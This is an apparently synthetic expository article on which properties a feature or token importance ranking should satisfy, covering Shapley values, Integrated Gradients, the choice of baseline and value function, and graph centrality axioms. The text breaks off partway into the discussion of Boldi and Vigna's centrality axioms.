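# Which properties should a token or feature importance ranking satisfy?

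## Scores, rankings and what an axiom demands of them

In machine learning, feature attribution explains a single output of a model by giving each part of the input, or feature, a score for its contribution to that output. Suppose a bank's model rates a loan application, and an attribution method gives the applicant's debts a score of −5 and her salary a score of +4. Sorting the features by the size of their scores, ignoring the sign, gives the ranking that people tend to act on, with debts first and salary second.

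Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and financial firms who use explanation methods in their daily work. For 21 of them, the most critical part of an explanation was the set of top features, typically the first five to ten. The order within that set mattered to 18, and 16 compared particular pairs, such as salary and credit score. All but one thought the raw numbers from different methods were not directly comparable. The sample is small and people were describing their own habits, but the results suggest that people get most of their information from the order. The mathematics of attribution mostly concerns the numbers, so the properties a ranking should satisfy need separate consideration.

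### What gets ranked, and in which order

For a language model, the items being scored are usually tokens, the words and word fragments that the model takes as input. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, score the tokens of a prompt without looking inside the model. They swap a token for one of its nearest neighbours in a numerical space of word meanings, sample many answers to the original prompt and to the altered one, and measure how much the two sets of answers differ. In one of their legal-advice examples, the answers depended on the alleged crime, as one would hope, but in another they depended on the person's name.

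Rankings can also cover things inside the network, which researchers confusingly call "features" too. An internal feature is a learned pattern of activity, such as one that occurs when the model is partway through an acronym, and is not part of the input.

Scores can be ranked by signed value or by absolute value. Ranking by signed value puts the salary (+4) above the debts (−5), because features that pushed the output up come first. Ranking by absolute value puts the debts first. Krishna and colleagues define the top features by absolute value, although 19 of their 25 interviewees also cared about the sign. The token scores of Rauba and colleagues are distances, which have no sign, so they don't require this choice.

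The usual way to rank features for a whole dataset is to average each feature's absolute score over all examples and sort from largest to smallest. *φ-Table* (2025) does this with SHAP values, a widely used kind of attribution, and warns that the result does not assign a single direction to a feature. For example, a feature that contributes +3 to half of the cases and −3 to the other half has an average absolute score of 3 and a signed average of 0. It ranks above a feature that always contributes +1 by average absolute score but below it by signed average.

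### What it means for a feature to be absent

A contribution is a difference, so it has to be measured against something. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) therefore defines an attribution relative to a baseline, a reference input that represents absence. For images the baseline might be an all-black picture, and for text a vector of zeros in place of the words. The paper's method also satisfies completeness, which means that the attributions add up to the output on the real input minus the output on the baseline.

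The choice of baseline alone can determine the ranking. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of a model that multiplies its two inputs, f = x₁·x₂, evaluated at (1, 1). With a baseline of (0, 0), changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, and the standard methods give each feature 1/2. With a baseline of (1, 0), the first feature already has its final value, so the attributions are 0 and 1 and the features are no longer tied. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to practice, a linear model of height, weight and gender with a baseline of all zeros. If the data code "male" as 0, being male gets an attribution of zero. If they code it as 1 and the model is adjusted to keep its predictions the same, the attribution becomes −10.

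Many methods compare more than two outputs. They use what the model would return if only some subset S of the features were present, and the rule that supplies this number is the value function, v(S). Few models accept an input with missing features. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020) point out in *Explaining by Removing* that a method that removes features therefore needs a convention for replacing them. The 26 methods they catalogue use zeros, grey pixels, blurring and many other replacements.

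Three conventions for filling in absent features matter most here. The fixed-reference convention uses the baseline's values, and v(S) is the model's output on the resulting hybrid. The marginal convention uses values from other examples in the data, regardless of the present features, and averages the outputs. The conditional convention also averages the outputs, but only over values that occur together with the present features.

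The difference shows up in an example from *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025), where the model f = x₁ returns its first feature and ignores its second. We can add numbers by assuming that each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability and that the second always equals the first, then explaining the output at (1, 1).

| Features present | v(S), fixed reference (0, 0) | v(S), marginal | v(S), conditional |
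|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| first only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| second only | 0 | 1/2 | 1 |
| both | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders in which the features could be added. The fixed reference gives Shapley values of (1, 0), the marginal convention gives (1/2, 0), and the conditional convention gives (1/4, 1/4). So the second feature, which the model never uses, ranks last under the first two conventions and ties for first under the third.

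This also happens with real data. Chen and colleagues describe a mortality model that does not use body mass index. Conditional Shapley values still rank it as highly important because it is correlated with arm circumference and blood pressure, which the model does use. That looks like an error if the goal is to learn what the formula contains, but less like one if the goal is to learn whether a model picks up a protected characteristic through its correlates. The marginal convention has a drawback too, since filling in the third row of the table requires running the model on (0, 1), an input that never occurs.

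The choice between the marginal and conditional conventions remains open. Gnasso (2026), in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance*, notes that recent releases of TreeSHAP, a popular program for models built from decision trees, default to the marginal convention. Gnasso uses the conditional one and treats the two as estimates of different quantities rather than better and worse estimates of the same one.

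### A computation drawn as a graph

A directed graph is a set of points, called nodes, with arrows, called edges, from some nodes to others. In a weighted graph, every edge has a number. A neural network already has roughly this form, but viewing it as a graph doesn't help much because it has too many raw units and they are too hard to interpret.

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) build a more readable graph, called an attribution graph, for a single prompt. They train a substitute for a language model's multilayer perceptrons that reconstructs their output from a small number of active internal features. The graph's nodes are the prompt's tokens, these active features, the scores of candidate next tokens, and error nodes for whatever the substitute fails to reproduce. An edge's weight is the activity of its source node times the strength of the connection to its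 target. *CRaFT* (2026) uses the same definition, with the strength written as a derivative, to look for the internal features behind a model's refusals.

Ameisen and colleagues hold the attention patterns fixed so that these weights add up. (Attention is how a language model moves information from one token to another.) In their running example, the model completes the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The graph shows strong paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to the answer, but almost no influence from "National". The researchers suspect that "National" acts mainly by affecting attention, which the graph leaves out. If a ranking based on this graph placed "National" low, that would not show that the word has no effect.

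We can also score the graph's nodes with a centrality, a function that assigns each node an importance based only on the structure of the graph.

### Axioms as rules about edits

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) describes the axiomatic approach as stipulating properties that narrow down the possible methods, sometimes to only one. Most of these properties state how the scores must behave when somebody edits something. For example, the dummy axiom requires a feature to get a score of zero if editing it never changes the output. Symmetry requires two features to get equal scores if swapping them never changes the output and they have equal values in the input and in the baseline.

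What matters is the thing that gets edited, and there are four candidates.

Stability axioms apply when the input changes but the network stays the same, for example when someone replaces a word or brightens a pixel. Sarpong and Commey list one called Lipschitz stability, which requires a constant L such that moving the input by some distance never moves the attributions by more than L times that distance.

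If the function changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every subset of the other features, the consistency axiom requires that the feature's attribution not fall.

An edit to the graph that computes a function may leave the function unchanged. For example, a network can compute 2x by sending x through one hidden unit with an outgoing weight of 2, or through two hidden units with outgoing weights of 1. Implementation invariance, which Sundararajan and colleagues treat as fundamental, requires x to get the same attribution in both networks. A centrality score that counts the edges leaving x violates this axiom, because it is twice as large in the second network.

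Finally, somebody can edit the training run by retraining from a different random start or on a slightly different sample. This usually changes both the weights and the function. *SHAP Stability in Credit Risk Management* (2025) compares the rankings from 100 trained models of credit-card default. The steadiest variable came first in 96 models and second in the other four. Kendall's W, a measure of agreement that reaches 1 when all the rankings are identical, was 0.98. The paper also reports that random orderings would be unlikely to agree this much, but that is a weak test of stability. Even when the overall W is high, variables ranked close together can still swap places.

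A claim that a ranking is "stable" or "invariant" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the edit. The same score can be unaffected by rewiring but very sensitive to a changed word. The four edits can also overlap in practice. Sundararajan and colleagues note that two training runs may produce different weights that compute the same function, in which case retraining has edited only the graph.

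### Why properties of scores do not carry over to rankings

In the loan example, the debts contribute −5 and the salary +4. Suppose the applicant pays off part of what she owes, and the contribution of the debts rises by 2, to −3, while the salary stays at +4. This is correct under any axiom about signed scores, because the change favoured the feature and its score went up. But in a ranking by absolute value, the debts drop from first place to second, because the same increase reduces their absolute value from 5 to 3.

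*Axioms for Centrality* (2013) proposes score monotonicity, which requires that a new edge pointing to a node raise that node's score, and observes that the same edge might raise other nodes' scores as well. If the node receiving the edge goes from 4 to 5 while another goes from 3 to 6, its score improves but its rank falls. Rank monotonicity, which requires that no node below the one receiving the edge end up above it, therefore has to be a separate axiom. It is not enough alone either, since a centrality that gives every node the same constant score satisfies it.

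Other axioms also lose content when scores are reduced to a ranking. Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, and (3, 1) and (1, 3) have the same sum but opposite rankings. The dummy axiom gives an irrelevant feature a score of zero, which puts it last when features are ranked by absolute value, but above every feature that pushed the output down when they are ranked by signed score. Symmetry produces ties, so a total ranking, which allows no ties, has to order the tied features by something other than their scores.

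### Why anyone uses axioms

For most models, nobody knows the true importance of the features, so a ranking can't be checked against it. Sundararajan and colleagues considered the usual substitute tests and found that none could distinguish a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or an artefact of the test. If scrambling the top-ranked pixels lowers the model's confidence, the cause may be that the picture no longer resembles the training data. Checking whether the important pixels lie on the object is also unreliable, because the model may use the background. In one of their photographs, of a cabbage butterfly, some of the credit went to the leaf, and the model may really have used it.

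Artificial data help somewhat. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026), which concerns heatmaps for image classifiers, pastes simple shapes onto crowded Where's Waldo scenes, so that it is reasonable to assume the model uses the shapes. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) aims to identify the features that drive the model's prediction. It distinguishes these from the features that determine the correct label, since a model may have learned the wrong thing.

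The difficulty remains even when the model is fully known. One of Gnasso's simulations uses a linear model of independent features with coefficients 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The true importances are 4, 1, 1, 0 and 0 because his measure uses squared errors, but someone who measures importance by the size of the coefficient would get 2, 1, 1, 0 and 0. The two measures rank the features in the same order here. For the product x₁·x₂, however, whether the features tie depends on the baseline, even though the function is fully known. Axioms are therefore partly a way to cope with missing evidence and partly a way to define "important".

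There are four main views on what importance should mean. The first is that importance is a share of the output, so the features' scores must add up to the output. The second is that importance is a position in a network, so it depends on the pattern of connections. The third, more practical view is that a ranking must show which features can change the answer, and even scores that add up to the output are of little use if they don't show this. The fourth is that no list of axioms is universal. Sarpong and Commey argue that every attribution method rests on assumptions, and that whoever publishes a ranking should publish those assumptions with it.

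## The view that importance is a share of the output

On this view, a model's output is a quantity to divide among its features. The mathematics comes from cost-sharing theory in economics, which studies how much each user of a service should pay towards the total cost. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) matches the model to the cost function, the features to the users, and the attributions to the amounts the users pay.

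Shares have a practical advantage over a bare ranking because they are in the units of the output and can be added up across features. Sundararajan and colleagues added up shares for a network that predicts whether a molecule will act on a given target. For one molecule, bonded pairs of atoms together contributed 46% of the prediction score, and all other pairs together contributed −3%.

The main argument for the view, though, is a theorem that only one way of dividing the output meets a few conditions that look like ordinary fairness. Lloyd Shapley proved it in 1953 for cooperative games, in which players earn something together and have to split it.

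### Shapley's axioms and why they leave one answer

Take a value function v and subtract v(∅), the output with no features present, from all its values, so that v(∅) = 0. The total to divide is then v(N), where N is the set of all n features. An attribution method φ turns v into n numbers, φ₁ to φₙ. Shapley's axioms are:

- Completeness: φ₁ + … + φₙ = v(N).
- Symmetry: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S ∪ {j}) for every set S that contains neither i nor j, then φᵢ = φⱼ.
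- Dummy: if v(S ∪ {i}) = v(S) for every set S, then φᵢ = 0.
- Additivity: the attributions for v + w are the attributions for v plus the attributions for w.

Additivity looks the least like a fairness condition. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) explains that when a model averages several smaller models, additivity means its attributions are the average of theirs. Sundararajan and Najmi defend additivity by arguing that attributions force a linear form onto the model, so they should at least preserve any linear structure it already has.

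The method that satisfies all four axioms is the Shapley value:

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)], summed over all sets S that do not contain i.

The fraction is the share of the n! possible orders in which exactly the features in S come before i, so the formula is i's average contribution over all orders of adding the features.

This average satisfies the axioms. In any one order the changes add up to v(N), so the averages do too. A dummy feature changes nothing in any order, so its average is zero. Two interchangeable features get the same average because each order can be paired with one in which they swap places. The formula is a sum of values of v with fixed weights, so adding two value functions adds their attributions.

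The harder part is showing that no other method satisfies them. The usual proof breaks v into unanimity games. For a set of features T and a number c, the unanimity game is worth c when every feature in T is present, and 0 otherwise. The axioms determine each feature's share of this game. Features outside T never change its value, so they get 0 by the dummy axiom. Features in T are interchangeable, so they get equal shares by symmetry, and completeness makes each share c/|T|.

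Every value function is a sum of such pieces. The coefficient c of a set T is v(T) minus the coefficients of all the smaller non-empty sets inside T. For a single feature, this is v({i}), and for a pair, it is the pair's value minus the coefficients of its two members. The value of any set S is then the sum of the coefficients of S and the smaller non-empty sets inside it, which is also the sum of the unanimity games at S. Additivity therefore requires φᵢ to be the sum of c/|T| over every T that contains i. Any method that satisfies the four axioms must return this number, and the Shapley value satisfies them, so it is the only method that does.

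### Three tokens worked through

Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a phrase, and we want to explain why it gives "not very good" a score of −3. The values below are invented, but they roughly follow the pattern we would expect from such a model.

| Tokens present | v(S) | Coefficient of the set |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | – |
| "not" | −2 | −2 |
| "very" | 0 | 0 |
| "good" | 4 | 4 |
| "not", "very" | −2 | 0 |
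| "not", "good" | −4 | −6 |
| "very", "good" | 8 | 4 |
| all three | −3 | −3 |

The coefficient of −6 is the effect of negation: "not" and "good" would add up to 2 if they did not interact, but together they score −4. Each token gets its own coefficient, half of the coefficient of each pair it belongs to, and a third of the coefficient of the full set:

- "not": −2 + 0/2 − 6/2 − 3/3 = −6
- "very": 0 + 0/2 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 1
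- "good": 4 − 6/2 + 4/2 − 3/3 = 2

Averaging over the six orders gives the same result.

| Order of arrival | Change from "not" | Change from "very" | Change from "good" |
|---|---|---|---|
| not, very, good | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| not, good, very | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| very, not, good | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| very, good, not | −11 | 0 | 8 |
| good, not, very | −8 | 1 | 4 |
| good, very, not | −11 | 4 | 4 |
| Average | −6 | 1 | 2 |

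The attributions sum to −3, and the ranking by absolute value is "not", "good", "very". The share of "good" is positive, yet deleting "good" from the full phrase would raise the score from −3 to −2. A share averages a feature's effect over all the contexts in which the feature might have appeared, so its sign can be the opposite of the effect's sign in the full phrase.

### Young's theorem and the consistency of SHAP

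The Shapley value can be singled out without additivity, which a sceptic could reject because it concerns sums of models that nobody may ever have built. In 1985 the economist H. Peyton Young proved that the Shapley value is the only method that satisfies completeness, symmetry and strong monotonicity. In the version of his theorem given in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (van Batenburg, 2025), strong monotonicity replaces both additivity and the dummy axiom. It requires that if a feature adds at least as much to every set under v as it does under w, its attribution under v must be at least as large as under w.

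If a feature makes the same contributions under v and w, the condition applies in both directions, so its two attributions must be equal. A feature's attribution can therefore depend only on its own contributions. The dummy axiom follows, because a feature that never contributes must get the same attribution as it would under a value function that is zero everywhere. Under that function, symmetry and completeness give every feature an attribution of zero.

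To find the attribution of any other feature, we can drop every unanimity game that does not involve it, because those pieces do not affect its contributions. For "very", this leaves the piece worth 4 for "very" and "good" and the piece worth −3 for all three tokens, which total 1. In this smaller game, "not" belongs only to the second piece, so the same argument gives it −1. The other two tokens belong to both pieces, so they are interchangeable and split the remaining 2 equally, which gives "very" an attribution of 1, as before. The general proof repeats these steps, with fewer pieces each time.

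Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, introduced SHAP and brought Young's result to machine learning under new names. Their "local accuracy" is completeness. Their "missingness" gives zero to any feature that is absent from the input under explanation. Their "consistency" forbids feature i's attribution to fall when a model f changes to f′ in i's favour, meaning that

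f′(S) − f′(S without i) ≥ f(S) − f(S without i) for every S,

Here f(S) is the output of f with only the features in S present. We turn f into a game by subtracting the constant f(∅), which cancels out of each difference and leaves Young's condition. van Batenburg proves the equivalence after restricting the condition to sets of features present in the input.

Lundberg and Lee also dropped symmetry, mistakenly believing that consistency made it redundant. Sundararajan and Najmi give a counterexample, a method that adds the features in one fixed order and credits each with the change it causes. These changes add up to the total. The method is also consistent, because a feature's credit is one of its contributions and so cannot fall when all of them rise or stay the same. But for the product x₁x₂x₃, with every feature equal to 1 and absent features almost always 0, it gives essentially all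 the credit to the last feature, while the Shapley value gives each feature a third.

Van Batenburg found a similar counterexample and repaired the theorem by restoring symmetry. The thesis also shows that the formula printed in the 2017 paper has the wrong weights, so in one small case its attributions sum to 1 when the output is 2. The theorem still appears without symmetry, for instance in *A Video Is Not Worth a Thousand Words* (2025). The omission matters especially for rankings, because the fixed-order method can put three interchangeable features in a strict order that reflects only how somebody chose to sequence them.

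### Integrated Gradients

In Shapley's games a player is either in or out, but a pixel can have any brightness. Robert Aumann and Shapley extended the theory to continuous quantities in 1974. Their rule raises all the quantities together, in proportion, from zero to their final amounts, and charges each one for the cost it adds along the way. Integrated Gradients is the same rule for a network F, an input x and a baseline x′:

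IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

As α goes from 0 to 1, the point inside the brackets moves in a straight line from the baseline to the input. The derivative measures how strongly the output responds to feature i at that point. The attribution is the average derivative along the line times the distance feature i moves.

Sundararajan and Najmi explain how Integrated Gradients relates to the Shapley value. They divide each feature's change from the baseline to the input into m small steps and treat each step as a separate player. The Shapley value then averages over random paths from the baseline to the input, each moving one feature by one step at a time. As m grows, these paths concentrate around the straight line between the baseline and the input, and for a smooth function the result approaches Integrated Gradients.

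Averaging along the line solves a problem with the plain gradient. Sundararajan and colleagues use the function 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into 0. The function rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat after that. At x = 2 the gradient is 0, so a score based on it is also 0, even though moving x from 0 to 2 produces the whole output. Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope between 0 and 2, which is 1/2, by the distance of 2, so x gets an attribution of 1. This satisfies their sensitivity axiom, which requires that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and the outputs differ, that feature's attribution is not zero.

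The other axioms follow from the formula:

- Completeness holds because integrating a function's gradient along a path gives the total change in the function.
- A dummy feature has a derivative of zero everywhere, so its attribution is zero.
- Derivatives of aF + bG combine in the same proportions as the functions. This gives linearity, which is additivity plus scaling.
- Implementation invariance holds because the formula contains only F and its derivatives.
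- Symmetry, which the 2017 paper calls symmetry preservation, holds because features that start and end at equal values stay equal all the way along the line.

The method usually needs only 20 to 300 gradient evaluations, whereas an exact Shapley value for a 100 × 100 image involves the orderings of its 10,000 pixels.

### What was wrong with the 2017 uniqueness claim

Any route from the baseline to the input defines an attribution method, which credits each feature with the change in output that its own movement along the route causes. The 2017 paper calls these path methods. It argued that Integrated Gradients is unique by making two claims, both false as stated. First, it claimed that path methods are the only methods that satisfy implementation invariance, dummy, linearity and completeness, citing a theorem that Eric Friedman proved for cost sharing in 2004. Second, it claimed that Integrated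 Gradients is the only path method that preserves symmetry.

Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022), in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions to Internal Neuron Attributions*, found that Friedman's theorem does not carry over from cost sharing to neural networks. In cost sharing, higher demand never lowers the cost and nobody pays a negative share, but a neural network's output can fall when an input increases, and attributions can be negative.

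Their counterexample uses F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 0). A route that never doubles back has to keep x₂ at 0, where the output is always 0, so both features get 0. A detour through (0, 1) and (1, 1) gives different attributions. Raising x₂ first changes nothing, because x₁ is still 0. Raising x₁ then increases the output to 1, and lowering x₂ brings it back to 0, so x₁ gets 1 and x₂ gets −1. The method satisfies all four axioms, but Friedman's theorem covers only averages of routes that never double back, and no such average could produce these numbers. The method also gives −1 to x₂ even though its value is the same in the input and the baseline.

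The repair is an extra axiom called non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no attribution be negative if the output never falls as features move from the baseline towards the input. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that the methods satisfying completeness, linearity, dummy and this axiom are exactly the weighted averages of path methods whose routes never double back. The proof adds to F a linear function steep enough that the sum never falls, applies Friedman's theorem to the sum, and then uses linearity to subtract the linear function's attributions. This works for smooth functions, and they extend the result to ReLU networks as long as the routes do not run along the network's kinks. They leave open whether every method that satisfies the original axioms is an average of path methods of some kind.

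The new axiom is easy to accept for input features but harder to accept for units inside the network. Conductance scores a neuron by the part of Integrated Gradients that flows through it. It is also a path method, and its path runs through the neurons' activation values. A neuron's activation can rise and then fall as the input moves away from the baseline, so this path can reverse direction.

Rankings by conductance can still be informative. Lundstrom and colleagues averaged conductance over the training images of ResNet-152, an image classifier, and switched off neurons in order of rank. In a convolutional layer, switching off the highest-ranked neurons first quickly destroyed the model's accuracy, while starting with the lowest-ranked generally preserved it better than a random order did. In the second-to-last layer, the order made little difference, which they attributed to importance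 being spread evenly across that layer.

The claim about symmetry failed for a simpler reason. Symmetry preservation only applies when two features have the same baseline value and the same input value. *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* (2021) points out that a method can take the straight line in those cases and any other route in the rest. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* gives an example in which feature i travels as x′ᵢ + (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)·t^((xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²) while t goes from 0 to 1. For F = x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1/2), Integrated Gradients gives each feature 0.25. On the bent route, x₂ moves early and x₁ later, and the attributions are 0.4 for x₁ and 0.1 for x₂. Both methods preserve symmetry, but Integrated Gradients ranks the features equally and the other method ranks x₁ first. *Guided Integrated Gradients*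 (2021), which adapts its route to reduce noise, also comes with a proof that it preserves symmetry.

### The repaired characterisations

*Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Daniel Lundstrom and Meisam Razaviyayn, final version 2025) gives four sets of conditions and soundly proves, for each set, that Integrated Gradients is the only method that satisfies it.

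| Methods considered | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Single routes that never double back | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality |
| All baseline methods | Completeness, linearity, dummy, symmetric monotonicity; for networks with kinks, also non-decreasing positivity |
| All baseline methods, on functions that a power series can represent | A fixed rule for dividing products of powers, continuity under polynomial approximation |

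Affine scale invariance requires attributions to stay the same when someone changes a feature's units, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and adjusts the model to match. It covers cases that symmetry alone leaves open. If every feature changes between the baseline and the input, we can choose units in which they all go from 0 to 1. The features then share their baseline and input values, so symmetry forces them to move together along the diagonal. Changing the units back gives the straight line in the original case. A stronger version of symmetry without scale invariance was not enough to establish this.

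Proportionality requires that if a function depends only on the sum of its features and the baseline is zero, the attributions are proportional to the features' values. Sundararajan and Najmi give the example of (x₁ + x₂)³ at (5, 1), where Integrated Gradients divides the output of 216 into 180 and 36, a ratio of 5 to 1. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that this axiom looks more sensible for paying out investors than for explaining a model.

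Symmetric monotonicity applies Young's idea to the attribution per unit, which is a feature's attribution divided by the distance it has moved from its baseline. If a function G responds at least as strongly to feature j as F does to feature i, everywhere between the baseline and the input, then j's attribution per unit under G must be at least as large as i's under F. F and G can be the same function, so if a model responds more strongly to j than to i throughout, and both features have increased by the same amount, j cannot have the lower signed attribution. Most of the axioms in this family fix sums or zeros, but this one directly constrains the order of two different features.

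The last characterisation starts from products of powers. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂, with a baseline of zero and both features equal to 2, Integrated Gradients divides the output in proportion to the exponents, giving 100/101 to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂. The Shapley value gives each feature half. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the unequal split more equitable. One could also argue that an equal split is reasonable, because setting either feature to zero would make the output zero. Both methods divide the whole output, but they disagree about what a share should reflect.

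### Why several methods can each be the only one

That comparison uses the Shapley value that Sundararajan and Najmi call baseline Shapley. It applies Shapley's formula to the fixed-reference value function, so an absent feature takes its baseline value. It often agrees with Integrated Gradients. One example is f = x₁ + 2x₁x₂ with baseline (0, 0) and input (3, 2), where the output is 15.

- Baseline Shapley: v is 3 with only x₁ present, 0 with only x₂, and 15 with both. So x₁ gets (3 + 15)/2 = 9 and x₂ gets (0 + 12)/2 = 6.
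- Integrated Gradients: the derivative with respect to x₁ is 1 + 2x₂, which is 1 + 4α along the line and averages 3, so x₁ gets 3 · 3 = 9. The derivative with respect to x₂ is 2x₁, or 6α, which also averages 3, so x₂ gets 2 · 3 = 6.

If we write a function as a sum of products of powers of each feature's difference from the baseline, baseline Shapley divides each product equally among the features in it, while Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to their exponents. The two methods agree whenever the features within each product have equal exponents. They disagree on (x₁ + x₂)³, where baseline Shapley gives 170 and 46 and Integrated Gradients gives 180 and 36, and on min(x₁, x₂), where Integrated Gradients credits only the smaller input.

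Both methods satisfy completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Shapley's proof does not rule this out, because it concerns features that are only present or absent. Once features can take intermediate values, Sundararajan and Najmi note, infinitely many methods satisfy the four axioms, and uniqueness requires further ones. Adding scale invariance and proportionality leads to Integrated Gradients. Adding scale invariance and demand monotonicity, under which raising a feature's value never lowers its attribution if the function never falls in that feature, leads to baseline Shapley. (Both results originally depended on a reduction to cost sharing with the same flaw as the 2017 claim, and Lundstrom and colleagues repaired that reduction with non-decreasing positivity.)

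A theorem can also get a unique answer by restricting which methods it considers. Baseline Shapley averages over n! paths, each of which switches the features on one at a time, so a theorem about single-path methods excludes it before any axiom applies. A single path has practical advantages, since it is faster to compute and avoids strange mixtures of the input and the baseline. With a black baseline, for example, Integrated Gradients only dims a picture, whereas baseline Shapley gives the model pictures with some pixels blacked out. But these advantages in convenience and realism have little to do with fairness.

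The most consequential choice is the value function v. Shapley's and Young's theorems take v as given, and Lundberg and Lee state theirs for a given way of removing features. Their SHAP values use the conditional convention. Sundararajan and Najmi list papers that retrain the model without the feature, average over the data in various ways, or substitute a baseline, and all of these papers can cite Shapley's theorem. For a linear model with coefficients βᵢ and feature means μᵢ, *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) gives βᵢ(xᵢ − μᵢ) as the attribution under the marginal convention. Baseline Shapley and Integrated Gradients produce the same number if the baseline is the mean, but the conditional convention in general does not.

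A small experiment by Sundararajan and Najmi shows how far apart the results can be. They trained a linear model to predict the progression of diabetes from ten features of 442 patients. The model used only three features: body mass index, blood pressure and one blood measurement. Baseline Shapley gave the other seven scores of zero, but conditional Shapley values, computed from the training data, gave them non-zero scores.

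Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data made matters worse. No two patients then shared a value on any feature, so any single feature was enough to identify a patient, and whichever feature came first in an order received all the credit. Averaging over the orders gave all ten features the same attribution, which eliminated the ranking. Treating similar values as equal partly restored it, but the paper gives no principled way to decide how similar the values must be.

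All of this is consistent with Shapley's theorem. The conditional scores satisfy his axioms for the conditional value function, under which an unused feature is not a dummy because knowing it changes the expected output. People usually want the dummy axiom to hold for the model itself. Sundararajan and Najmi conclude that the variety of Shapley values leaves the uniqueness result "meaningless". That is too strong, since the theorem still excludes every other division of a given v. But the theorem doesn't determine which v to use, and in this experiment whether there was a ranking at all depended on that choice.

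The choice of baseline is similarly open, which can be useful. When a bank refuses a loan, an explanation is more helpful if it focuses on what the applicant can change. Sundararajan and Najmi suggest a baseline that matches the applicant on the features they can't change. If the baseline uses the applicant's own age, age gets a score of zero however heavily the model relies on it, and the whole difference in output goes to features such as a missing high school diploma.

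## The view that importance is a position in a network

A feature's share of the output measures how much it contributed but not the route its contribution took, which sometimes matters. A scientific paper with only three citations may have shaped its field if the three papers citing it were widely read, and a count of its direct citations would miss this. The strongest case for the network view is that influence often passes through many intermediate steps, so a node's importance depends on its position among all the others. On this view, axioms should state how adding, removing or changing nodes and edges affects the scores.

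*An Axiom System for Feedback Centralities* (Was and Skibski, 2021) makes the idea precise by describing a process in which every node starts with some amount of, say, money. At each step, all the money moves along the outgoing edges to the next nodes and is multiplied by a factor a, which shrinks it. A node's score is the total it holds over the whole process. In a chain X → Y → Z where every node starts with 1 unit and a is 1/2, X scores 1, Y scores 1.5 and Z scores 1.75. Deleting the edge from X to Y lowers Z's score to 1.5, whereas a score based only on each node's immediate surroundings would stay the same for Z, because none of Z's own edges has changed.

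Z ranks first because most centralities score a node by what reaches it. We can find the nodes that send out the most influence by reversing every edge and applying the same formulas.

### Seven measures of position

Everybody agrees that the centre should rank first in a star, a graph where one node connects to all the others and they connect only to it. *Axioms for Centrality*, by the computer scientists Paolo Boldi and Sebastiano Vigna, traces much of the disagreement about other graphs back to this agreement. The centre of a star has the most neighbours, is closest to every other node, lies on the most shortest paths and receives the most paths of any given length, and each of these properties has become a separate measure of centrality.

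In the definitions below, the distance d(y, x) is the number of edges on the shortest path from y to x, or infinity if no path exists.

- Degree is the number of edges pointing to x.
- Closeness is 1 divided by the sum of the distances d(y, x). The sum leaves out nodes that can't reach x.
- Harmonic centrality is H(x) = Σ 1/d(y, x), summed over all other nodes y. A node that can't reach x adds 1/∞, which counts as 0.
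- Betweenness takes every pair of other nodes, finds the fraction of the shortest paths between them that pass through x, and adds up these fractions.
- Eigenvector centrality makes a node's score proportional to the sum of the scores of the nodes pointing to it: E(x) = (1/λ) Σ E(y), summed over those nodes. The constant λ is the largest eigenvalue of the graph's adjacency matrix, the table that has a 1 for each edge and a 0 elsewhere.
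- Katz centrality adds a starting amount b(x) and a decay factor a: K(x) = b(x) + a Σ K(y), summed over the nodes y that point to x.
- PageRank, which Google's founders designed for ranking web pages, also divides each node's score by its number of outgoing edges, d⁺(y): P(x) = b(x) + a Σ P(y)/d⁺(y).

Katz centrality and PageRank are both sums over paths, so they aren't circular even though each score depends on other scores. If every node starts with 1, each path of length t that ends at x, including paths that revisit nodes, adds aᵗ to x's Katz score. The number of paths can grow quickly with length, so the sum is finite only if a is below 1/λ. As a approaches that limit, the Katz ranking approaches the eigenvector ranking, which compares how fast the number of incoming paths grows. PageRank is finite for every a below 1, and people usually choose a value such as 0.85.

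### Size, density and score monotonicity

Boldi and Vigna propose three axioms as minimum requirements for centrality, not as a definition of it. Two of the axioms use test graphs built from a clique, in which every node points to every other, and a directed cycle, in which each node points only to the next.

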